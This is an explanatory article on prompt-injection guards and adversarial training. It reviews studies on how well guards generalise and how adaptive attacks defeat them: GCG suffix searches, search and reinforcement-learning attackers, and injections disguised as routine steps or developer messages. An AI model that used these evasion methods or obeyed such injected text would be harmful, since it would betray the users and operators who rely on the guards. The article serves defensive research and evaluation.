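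The search for attacks can be slow, but it must reliably find the worst one. For images, algorithms that need little compute find stronger attacks than any person can. For language models, Nasr and colleagues report that human experts routinely beat automated methods. A guard trained on the strongest attacks that software can find may therefore be training against attacks much weaker than the maximum in the objective.

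It is also unclear what to put in S. For images, researchers can forbid any pixel from changing by more than a set amount, and a program can check this quickly. An email has no comparable limit, because the stranger can write anything that still gets the assistant to forward the figures. A developer can search a narrow set, such as ten extra tokens at the end of a message, but the training covers only that set.

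Howe and colleagues tested whether models trained against adversarial suffixes also resist attack tokens placed elsewhere in the text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the tokens appeared nine-tenths of the way through, and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start. Translating a request or giving it a new pretext seems like a bigger change than moving the attack tokens.

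Labeling the attacked examples is a further problem. A digit 3 with slightly altered pixels is still a 3, so Goodfellow and colleagues could copy the original label, but a rewritten injection may no longer be an injection. Suppose a program rewrites the stranger's email until the guard gives it a low score, and ends up with a remark that sales figures usually come out on Fridays. The guard is right to pass this. The easiest way to get a low score from a good guard is to write something harmless, so a search for texts that pass will tend to find harmless ones. If the developer labels them all "malicious", the guard learns to block ordinary mail.

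Someone therefore has to check the labels. In two of Howe and colleagues' tasks, the examples were constructed so that the attack couldn't change the right answer, and in the others the team checked a random sample by hand. Cao and colleagues put a validator between the attacking model and the guard to discard candidates that no longer pursue the attack's goal, look out of place on the page or aren't valid injections. This is probably necessary, but an automatic check also makes mistakes. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used to judge attacks can be manipulated themselves, so a long search may find texts that exploit the validator's errors.

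### What the guard can see

Suppose the search were perfect and every label correct. A guard could still fail because it lacks the information it needs, as a very small example shows. Let each of these features be 1 if it is present in an email and 0 if it isn't:

- x1: phrases that try to override instructions
- x2: odd formatting
- x3: a request for an action that the user did not ask for

A guard can work out x1 and x2 from the email alone, but it also needs to see the user's request to work out x3. It flags any email that scores above 0. The table gives the scores under four possible formulas.

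| Email | (x1, x2, x3) | 2·x1 − 1 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 1 | 2·x3 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with override phrases | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Attack with odd formatting | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Attack in plain, friendly wording | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary harmless email | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Security newsletter quoting an injection | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

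The guard starts with 2·x1 − 1, which catches the attack with override phrases but misses the one with odd formatting. The developer adds the missed attack to the training data, and retraining gives 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1. The new guard catches both, so a test on those two kinds of attack would show 100% recall.

The friendly attack still gets through, and more training won't help. If a guard's only inputs are x1 and x2, that attack and an ordinary harmless email are both (0, 0), so any formula gives them the same score and the guard must flag both or pass both. A larger model or a better search wouldn't change this. If the system also gives the guard the user's request, the guard can use x3, and a weight on x3 catches all three attacks.

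Training can teach a guard to make better use of its input, but it can't supply information that the guard never receives. For this reason, Cao and colleagues designed their guard to receive the user's instruction, the page's code and a screenshot. They point out that a guard that receives only text will miss an injection that appears only in an image, and one that receives only screenshots will miss an injection in the page's code.

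A real guard has to infer x3 by comparing two texts, and it can get it wrong. For example, a colleague's email may ask the employee to send some slides. This is harmless, even though the employee never asked the assistant to send anything. The guard would have to work out whether the email is meant as a request to the employee or as an attempt to steer the assistant. Showing the guard the user's request makes some attacks detectable, but some cases remain ambiguous.

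### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

The newsletter in the last row of the table is a hard harmless example, meaning a harmless text with features that usually accompany attacks. The guard's first two formulas flag it, and so does the formula with equal weights on all three features. If the developer trains only on attacks and ordinary emails, training does not penalize a weight on x1. Adding the newsletter with its correct label penalizes that weight and pushes the guard towards 2·x3 − 1, which gets all five emails right.

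Without such examples, training on each new batch of attacks pushes the guard to flag more text. The min-max objective already counters this if the developer applies it to both labels. When y is "harmless", the inner search looks for harmless rewrites that the guard wrongly flags. Attackers usually have no use for these rewrites, so attack collections don't contain them, and the developer has to produce them separately.

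Cao and colleagues generated their harmless examples in almost the same way as their attacks. For a given page and user request, a model wrote text for the same kind of location, such as a pop-up or a comment, but without an attack goal. Their main training set has 90,802 harmless samples and 86,783 malicious ones. Because it includes harmless pop-ups, the guard can't learn from it that pop-ups are dangerous. The idea is the same as the SingGuard Team's matched pairs, except that this guard also sees the context.

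This kind of contrast helps little when a detector has no context and an attack reads as ordinary business. In one attack that Nasr and colleagues found, the text presented deleting a file as a routine step required by company policy. Similarly, in the example with three features, a guard that receives only x1 and x2 gets the same input, (1, 0), for the newsletter and the attack with override phrases. Their labels are opposite, so training on both can't separate them. With the logarithmic loss, the guard does best by giving (1, 0) a probability equal to the share of attacks among such emails in its training data. If 75 out of 100 are attacks, it will give all of them 0.75. That score is far too high if only 10 in 100 such emails in the company's real mail are attacks, and the operator can discover this only by testing the guard on that mail.

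## Do guards trained on known attacks recognise unfamiliar ones?

A guard will face distribution shift, meaning that some of the attacks it encounters will differ from its training data. Suppose the company has trained its guard on the stranger's courteous email. The stranger's next email might make the same request while posing as an auditor instead of a supplier. Another attacker might write in a style absent from the training data, and a third might use a program to add a string of tokens that no person would write.

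None of these attackers needs to know anything about the guard. An attacker who studies it will probably succeed more often, so a defender can hope for little better than the guard's results on merely unfamiliar attacks.

### Variants of a known attack

If a guard could learn a whole family of attacks from one example, a developer would only have to notice each new trick once. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this idea on jailbreaks. They placed Llama Guard 2, a generative guard from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in front of three language models and attacked the combination with six published jailbreak strategies. One strategy writes the harmful request in a cipher, and another approaches it gradually over a conversation. They then trained the guard further:

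1. They gave another language model one successful jailbreak from each strategy.
2. That model summarised the strategy and wrote jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful goals, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The team trained the guard on the results, along with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT.
4. They set the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before the training.

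The test included new jailbreaks of the same six types, as well as altered versions of those types that the guard had not seen. For example, the guard had trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. It had also trained on requests hidden in a table or a program to be completed, and the altered version hid the request in a paragraph.

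Training on one example per strategy cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on familiar versions of the attacks and more than 15 on altered ones. The guard had learned more than the exact form of its examples, but modestly altered attacks were still much more likely to get through than familiar ones.

The machine-written jailbreaks helped a lot. When the team only repeated the original examples in training, the attacks' average success rate over both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set. Each machine-written jailbreak was meant to keep the idea of the original attack while varying its goal and wording, which makes the guard more likely to learn that idea. The jailbreaks therefore differ from the random changes in Goodfellow and colleagues' image experiments, which taught a network almost nothing.

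Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which block messages containing particular patterns. After one example per strategy, the rules reduced familiar attacks more than 15-fold. When the attacks were altered, however, the rules lost much more of their effect than the trained guard did. One would expect this if the rules captured an attack's wording and the guard captured somewhat more.

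These results are from 2024 and the models are now old, so the gap between 240 and 15 is more informative than either number. The results also concern jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, with one small exception. One jailbreak strategy fills a prompt with many sample answers, and to get it past the guard, the team added instructions to judge each sample safe. This is prompt injection aimed at the guard, but the averages don't show how well the guard learned to resist it.

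Every attack in the test used one of six strategies that the guard had seen once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guard would recognise an unfamiliar strategy. The harmless requests in both training and the test came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low refusal rate may partly reflect a better fit to that collection.

The method also requires someone to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues think it suits harms that build up over many small failures better than harms that a single answer can cause. An injection that forwards the sales figures is closer to the second kind, because the figures would already have been sent even if the company trained its guard on that email the next day.

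### Attacks from another source

The altered jailbreaks were still similar to the training examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how well detection works when both the attacks and the harmless texts come from an unfamiliar dataset. The experiment used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include indirect injections, but also jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and attempts to extract a secret password.

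The classifier is a probe, like those Ye and colleagues used to study role tags. It uses 4,096 numbers from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, to estimate the probability that the text is malicious. A company running an open model could use such a probe as a guard, but the probe isn't a separate text classifier like Prompt Guard.

Researchers usually test a classifier by cross-validation. They shuffle all their samples, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test. The test samples in each round are new to the classifier, but it has trained on others from the same datasets, with the same formatting and often the same authors.

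Fomin instead leaves out one dataset at a time, training on all the others and testing on the missing one. Fomin merged two similar datasets for this purpose, so there were 17 rounds. Researchers in other areas already used this procedure, but Fomin writes that it had not been adopted for detecting attacks on language models.

AUC measures how often a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless text. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random scores get about 0.5. The probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin tested it on whole datasets left out of training. It therefore put about 4 in 1,000 pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation, and about 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar datasets.

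Some of this fall may come from the way Fomin combined the results. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, and an AUC requires both, so the figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If some probes give generally higher scores than others, pooling lowers the AUC even when each probe ranks texts well. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't require pooling, and it usually fell too. Six datasets had official test samples, which allow this comparison:

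| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy after training only on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless text | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-playing, harmless text | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless text | 97.9% | 96.7% |
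| Deepset | Overrides, political bias, harmless text | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples, so small differences mean little, but four of the gaps are over 16 percentage points.

The probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of harmless Enron emails when it had not trained on any, compared with 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails. This is worrying for the email assistant, and a test with only new attacks would miss it. When the probe had trained only on other datasets, it caught 71.4% of the attacks in LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails.

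Fomin repeated the comparison with probes on three more models, and their AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Results on individual datasets varied widely. Without training on InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in tool responses, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of them, while the probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Both probes had almost perfect cross-validation scores, so a developer could not have used those scores to predict which one would fail.

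### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

If a dataset contains only attacks, a classifier that recognises its formatting can label every sample in it correctly without having learned to detect attacks. To test how easily this could happen, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same 4,096 numbers as the probe, and 96.6% using another representation of the text. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

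That other representation came from a sparse autoencoder, a model that breaks a language model's activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and checked whether it gave each one a similar weight when a dataset was missing. The score is:

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight on feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i. If leaving out one dataset reduces a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.06, its score is 0.03, which means the feature was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin found a real feature with this score. It looked like a good sign of an attack because it was active much more often on malicious texts than on harmless ones.

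Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts explain the fall in AUC. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap also wasn't limited to datasets with a single label. On five datasets with a more even mixture of attacks and harmless text, accuracy was 12.5 points lower than in cross-validation.

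The problem may be hard to fix because some of what identifies a dataset also seems to be useful for recognising attacks. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 activation directions that best identified which dataset an example came from. This should have helped if information about the source were separate from information about attacks, but average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

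Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, and the best improved average accuracy by 0.7 points. The abstract lists "adversarial training" among the remedies that failed, but this refers to domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to identify which dataset an example came from and the main model learns a representation that prevents this. Fomin did not test training on attacks written to fool the probe.

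Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the probe's training data. Average accuracy on the three indirect injection datasets was 62.3% when the probe could train on the other two and 61.6% when it trained on none of the three, so known indirect injections gave it very little help with injections from another source. Accuracy on one of the three, LLMail, was 9.9 points higher without the other two. By contrast, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when the probe trained on neither of the two datasets in that category. Harmful requests may have more in common across datasets than indirect injections do.

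### Released guards on other people's tests

Fomin ran several released guards on the same collection. These are the results on indirect injections, with the share of harmless texts each guard flagged:

| Classifier | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset's detector | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
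| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Fomin's probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 raised far fewer false alarms than the probe, so the table alone doesn't show which is better. Fomin reports that the probe still caught more indirect injections when the false positive rates matched. The released guards may also have been trained on some of these public datasets, which would make their results better than they would be on unfamiliar attacks. Even so, 37.3% is far below the 97.5% that Meta reported for Prompt Guard 2 on its own jailbreak benchmark. Meta's narrow definition of an attack explains some of that difference, since many indirect injections don't explicitly override anything.

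A general-purpose model can also act as a guard without any training on attacks, but how many it catches then depends heavily on its prompt. When Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and changed only the prompt, the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%. Fomin got the 93% by prompting the model to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt the model also flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails.

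Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, tested guards with attacks that fit the application. Each attack opens with a request that the application would normally receive, such as a question about Python or shares, then changes the subject and adds a malicious instruction. They had GPT-4o rewrite the transition to avoid the trigger words that guards look for. They also made harmless requests that contain such words. A guard that relies on those words should therefore miss the attacks and flag the harmless requests.

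The test covers six kinds of application, and the table shows the range of results across them. All the attacks are direct injections in a single message, so the test doesn't cover injections in fetched emails or web pages.

| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0% | 24–100% |
| Deepset | 0–1% | 17–100% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 15–31% | 27–82% |
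| Fmops | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 36–100% | 1–100% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 7–16% | 3–13% |

The first Prompt Guard caught every attack, but in five of the six applications it also flagged practically every harmless request, so its verdicts there didn't help tell the two apart. Fmops flagged neither attacks nor harmless requests.

In five applications, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless requests, so its verdicts were almost always wrong. Reliance on trigger words could explain this, because the test puts those words only in the harmless requests. But swapped labels in the evaluation could also explain it, and InjecGuard behaved quite differently on Python questions. I would want someone to repeat the measurement before drawing strong conclusions from it.

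GPT-4o did best among the existing models, but it had also helped write the test. Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge the possible bias and report that human reviewers agreed with about 90% of its labels.

Kholkar and Ahuja then trained their own guards, one each for Python, films and shares, on attacks and harmless requests from the same generator plus the public data that InjecGuard had used. These guards missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless requests, but the test samples came from the same generator and the same application as the training samples. On three outside benchmarks, the guards' accuracy was 81%, 75% and 66%, which they describe as comparable to InjecGuard's, so the extra training had no clear benefit beyond the kind of attack it covered.

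That can still be worthwhile, because a company that knows its application can generate attacks that fit it and will probably block more of them. But it shouldn't expect the near-zero error rates to continue when someone else writes the attacks.

### Comparing the text with the task

The most encouraging results on unfamiliar data come from a detector that also looks at what the protected model is supposed to do. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides inputs into three classes. A misaligned instruction tries to override the intended task, an aligned instruction supports it, and a non-instruction input does neither. If the employee asks for help with grammar, a tool's reply might contain advice to shorten the sentences. A guard should let this instruction through because it serves the employee's purpose.

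Their detector uses attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer of the model has many attention units, called heads. For token i of the untrusted text and token j of the instruction it should serve, the attention values from every head in every layer form a list z_ij. One version of the detector averages these lists over all pairs of tokens and passes the result to a small classifier. The other processes each list with a small network before averaging. This should help when only a few words in a long email are suspicious, because averaging first can hide their effect.

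Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate training and test data for ten imaginary agents in each of eight fields, such as coding, shopping and messaging. They trained on eight agents per field and tested on the other two. With Qwen3 8B as the protected model, both versions missed at most 1% of misaligned instructions and flagged at most 1% of other inputs. Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 95% of the direct attacks and 70% of the indirect ones. Many of these attacks only contradict a rule in the system prompt, for example by asking for code it forbids, so Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack may exclude them.

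All of that data came from one generator, like the data for Kholkar and Ahuja's guards. But Jia and colleagues also tested the detector further from home. They trained it on four fields and tested it on the other four, and the version that processes each pair first still had error rates close to zero. They then used two benchmarks by other researchers, with no training on either:

- On the part of IHEval where attacks arrive in tool responses, this version made almost no mistakes. On the part where a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt, it missed 4–10% of attacks, depending on the protected model, and flagged up to 6% of requests that followed the rule.
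- On OpenPromptInjection, it missed at most 5% of attacks and flagged at most 6% of harmless inputs, across five types of injection. The simpler version missed none, but flagged 3–15% of harmless inputs.

This loss is much smaller than the ones Fomin found. A likely reason is that the detector can compare the text with the task. The third class seems to have contributed less. When Jia and colleagues trained the simpler version to separate misaligned instructions from everything else, its errors rose by no more than a few points.

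The comparison with Fomin's work is limited, though, because Jia and colleagues used two outside benchmarks, while Fomin left out each of 17 datasets in turn. If Fomin had tested only on InjecAgent and SafeGuard, the Llama probe would have looked excellent too. The OpenPromptInjection test also used only 100 examples, and zero misses in 100 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

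Jia and colleagues also let an attacker with full access to the simpler version adapt to it. Using GCG, the token-replacement search, they changed each injection to lower this loss:

L = CE(r, r′) + λ · (−log p)

CE(r, r′) is small when the protected model's answer r matches the attacker's chosen answer r′. The detector's probability that the text is misaligned is p, and λ, set to 0.1, is the weight the attacker gives to p. After 50 steps, the detector missed 5–8% of the attacks instead of none. But even without the detector, the injections' success rates on the protected models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. Jia and colleagues see a trade-off in which hiding an injection makes it less effective.

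I don't think the experiment shows that much. It ran GCG for only 50 steps, whereas Nasr and colleagues describe a usual run as 500. The loss as printed also has the wrong sign for its stated purpose. Because −log p gets smaller as p gets larger, minimising it would make the injection easier to detect. This may be a misprint. But the search was supposed to make the model give the attacker's answer, and the model gave it less than half as often afterwards, which suggests that the search was weak.

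### Attacks produced by a different method

An attack can also be unfamiliar because it was found by a different search method. Howe and colleagues varied the search method while keeping the classifier's task fixed. They used six tasks: recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. None of these is injection detection. Spam detection is the closest to guarding an inbox, and the password task somewhat resembles injection because the prompt tells the model to ignore anything after the password and the attack adds text there.

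They attacked two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, in three ways. GCG added ten tokens. BEAST built a 25-token ending from promising candidates without using gradients. The weakest attack kept drawing sets of ten random tokens until the model made a mistake or the attempts ran out.

Against the method used in training, the defence worked well. Five rounds of training on GCG attacks brought the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The training also helped against GCG with twice as many steps. What happened with other methods depended on their strength:

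- **From strong to weak.** Models that had trained on GCG also became much more resistant to BEAST. This held for all sizes, in proportion to how well they resisted GCG.
- **From weak to strong.** Training on random tokens helped little against GCG. The success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule about unexpected endings, which the larger ones already had little need for.

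This supports training a guard on the strongest attacks available, but it doesn't show that the guard will resist stronger ones. It also concerns strings of odd tokens, and a well-written email that fits the company's business is a different kind of attack, not just a weaker one.

The position of the added tokens mattered too. As described earlier, no model reliably resisted tokens at the start of the text. The team ran each of these tests only once because they were slow, but the failure is still striking, since the attack method and the task were unchanged. Results also depended on the difficulty of the task. With tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, even the smallest models coped when detecting spam, but the half-billion-parameter Qwen model did not when judging harmlessness.

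### Whether scale favours the attacker or the defender

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Before adversarial training, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance but more computing power, because each example costs more to process. Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on training. On their graphs, the relationship is roughly:

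A = c · D^s

D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, c is a constant that depends on the model, and s is the slope on a graph with logarithmic scales. For every model size they studied, s was less than 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much on training would only double the attacker's costs. The attacker therefore gains if both sides increase their spending at the same rate. (The defender pays for training once, while A is the cost of attacking a single input, so the slope says more than the absolute amounts.)

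Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued beyond the sizes they tested, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the slopes of these curves were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. A company that used a larger guard to gain this advantage would also lose much of the speed and low cost of a small one.

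## Do hardened guards hold when the attacker adapts to them?

In most of the tests described so far, the attackers wrote their attacks without seeing how the guard responded to them. Developers usually test their own defences the same way. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most reported success rates still come from fixed sets of hand-written injections. One widely used set comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment with 97 tasks for an agent that uses simulated email, banking, travel and chat software. The attacker's text appears in the data that the agent's tools return. *AgentDojo* describes its supplied attacks as relatively simple, so they are an easy test for a guard.

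### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, using the methods they expected to work best against each. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the defences are special prompts, such as one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Three are protected models that their developers trained on attacks. Four are guards, and the last two rely on a hidden prompt that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

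Every attack ran in a loop, which proposed a text, scored the result, kept the best candidates and used them to propose new ones. The attackers differed in how they found new texts and in what they could see:

- The team used the gradient attack on only one defence, a prompt called RPO that is meant to stop jailbreaks, and succeeded 96% of the time.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, the team updated the attacking model's weights according to the scores. This model also received the part of each defence's paper that explains the method.
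- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new texts at a time after reading earlier attempts and the responses to them. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search could build on partial successes. Against guards, the search also received the guard's verdict and confidence score.
- For the human attack, over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

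### Results for the guards

The team tested the guards with the search attack and the human contest. The search used 80 AgentDojo pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. It succeeded on a pair only if the agent did what the attacker wanted, so the text had to get past the guard and work on the protected model. The table shows the results for two protected models. "Fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard attack, which never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

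| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

The search could use up to 800 queries per pair, and the medians cover only pairs where it succeeded. The Protect AI rows leave out some goals that the guard made impossible by deleting the secret the attacker wanted, so they aren't exactly comparable with the other rows.

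PIGuard is the clearest example of a guard that held against a fixed attack but not an adaptive one. It blocked the standard attack completely, but the search then succeeded on 71% of pairs. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Prompt Guard and Model Armor (a proprietary Google service) provide only weak evidence about adaptation, because with Gemini they barely reduced the standard attack's success rate, from 30% to 26% and 28% respectively.

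Many of the successful texts looked harmless and showed no clear intention to override the user. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step, such as sending a confirmation required before a list of participants becomes available. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a guard can't flag such texts, especially out of context, without also flagging many more harmless ones. The three-feature guard in the earlier example had the same problem.

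People together did even better than the search. On the 29 combinations of scenario, defence and model that both tried, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

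The contest is less useful for measuring how much a guard helps. In the scenario with Prompt Guard 2, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the guard, compared with 9.3% without it. The guard probably didn't make the agent follow injected instructions more often. Different people may have entered the two challenges, or entrants may have practised on one before trying the other.

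### Protected models trained on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences used adversarial training, but on the protected model instead of a guard. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. In all three cases, the developers trained on attacks they had generated in advance, partly with simple rules and partly by optimisation.

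None of them withstood the new attacks:

| Defence | Attack used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | The model produced the attacker's phrase in every case tested |
| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% success on a set of harmful requests |
| Meta SecAlign | Search | 96% success, compared with a reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks |

Most of the reinforcement learning attacks imitated messages from the system's developer. They exploited the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured with probes, and training on earlier attacks hadn't removed that confusion.

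Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why training on a fixed set of attacks fails. Existing collections of attacks are small, so a model can learn their peculiarities instead of what makes them attacks. Attackers can also write anything they like, so real attacks will always differ from the training data. In most of machine learning, an overfitted model is still partly useful, but an attacker will look for the cases where it fails.

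This explanation fits the history of image classifiers, but the experiments don't test it directly. The defensive prompts failed about as badly, although two of the three involved no training on attacks. DataSentinel, a detector trained against an optimising attacker, also failed. A direct test would run the same adaptive attack on two copies of one model, one trained on a fixed set of attacks and the other on attacks optimised during training.

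The training did slow the search down. The median number of queries before a success rose from 14 for Llama 3.3 70B to 37 for Meta SecAlign, which was built from it. Chawin Sitawarin worked on both the search attack and the StruQ defence.

### Adding more layers

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined multiple guardrails, but they don't publish separate figures for these combinations. They do give figures for another kind of layering, in which a guard is placed in front of Meta SecAlign. With Prompt Guard in front, the search succeeded on 95% of pairs, practically the same as without it. With PIGuard, it succeeded on 64%, and the median number of queries rose to 93.

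*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for a tool that combines different kinds of detectors. One detector looks for changes in writing style and ignores very short texts. When the attacks were short enough to exploit this, its detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20. This is weak evidence because the test used only 20 inputs, the developer tested their own tool, and the attacks were adapted to only one detector. The result shows that one detector can catch a text that another misses, but an attacker who gets feedback from the full set can search for a text that evades all of them.

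### An attacker who has the weights

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences against indirect injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, seven months before Nasr and colleagues published their results. Their attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. The eight included a language model used as a judge, a filter for text that doesn't read naturally, an agent trained on examples of resisted attacks, and Protect AI's detector.

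To beat a detector, they used GCG to add a string of tokens that lowers two losses at once:

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to start carrying out the attacker's instruction. L_detect is low when the detector rates the text as very likely harmless, and α sets the balance between the two. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.5 and one string has an L_attack of 0.2 and an L_detect of 3.0, while another has 0.9 and 0.3. The weighted totals are 1.6 and 0.6, so the search picks the second string, which works less well on the agent but is much better at fooling the detector. Protect AI's detector splits text into tokens differently from the agent, so for that detector the search alternated between improving one loss and improving the other.

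Attacks adapted through optimisation defeated all eight defences, succeeding against each in more than 50% of 100 test cases. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. Training the first agent on attacks cut the success rate of the original injections from 56% to 12%, but the adapted attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time.

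The agents ran on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are small and now old. Zhan and colleagues also compare their optimised attacks with the original injections on an undefended agent, so some of the increase in attack success may come from optimising against the agent, which would have raised success even without a defence. The fall in the detection rate doesn't have this problem because it measures only the detector.

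The two papers show that Protect AI's detector has at least two weaknesses. Zhan and colleagues got past it with strings of tokens that make little sense to a person, and Nasr and colleagues did so with fluent sentences. A developer who trained the detector on one kind of attack would still have to worry about the other.

### Is this attacker realistic?

The stranger who writes to the email assistant can't see the guard's score and doesn't have hundreds of free attempts. Nasr and colleagues chose a stronger attacker to find out whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if someone can break it with a day of computing on rented hardware. Computer security usually holds defences to this standard, and designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

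The attacks didn't need a large query budget. Successful searches against the guards typically took between 21 and 93 queries, depending on the guard and the protected model, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. Knowledge of the defence wasn't essential either, though it helped. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden prompt, runs the agent a second time with a different task and compares the tool calls. When the protected model was Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

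Feedback is harder for an outsider to get. An outsider can read the scores of a downloaded guard, but the search also had the protected agent's response to every attempt. To get similar responses, an outsider would have to build an imitation of the company's agent, and an attack that works on the imitation may fail on the original.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), attacks optimised on two open models with about 4 billion parameters didn't transfer to GPT-5. When another copy of GPT-5 wrote attacks directly against GPT-5, about 5% succeeded, and with four tries the attacker succeeded in 30% of cases. An attacker therefore gains a lot from practising on the right model. To do that, outsiders can rent access to many commercial models, but they would need to find out which one the company uses.

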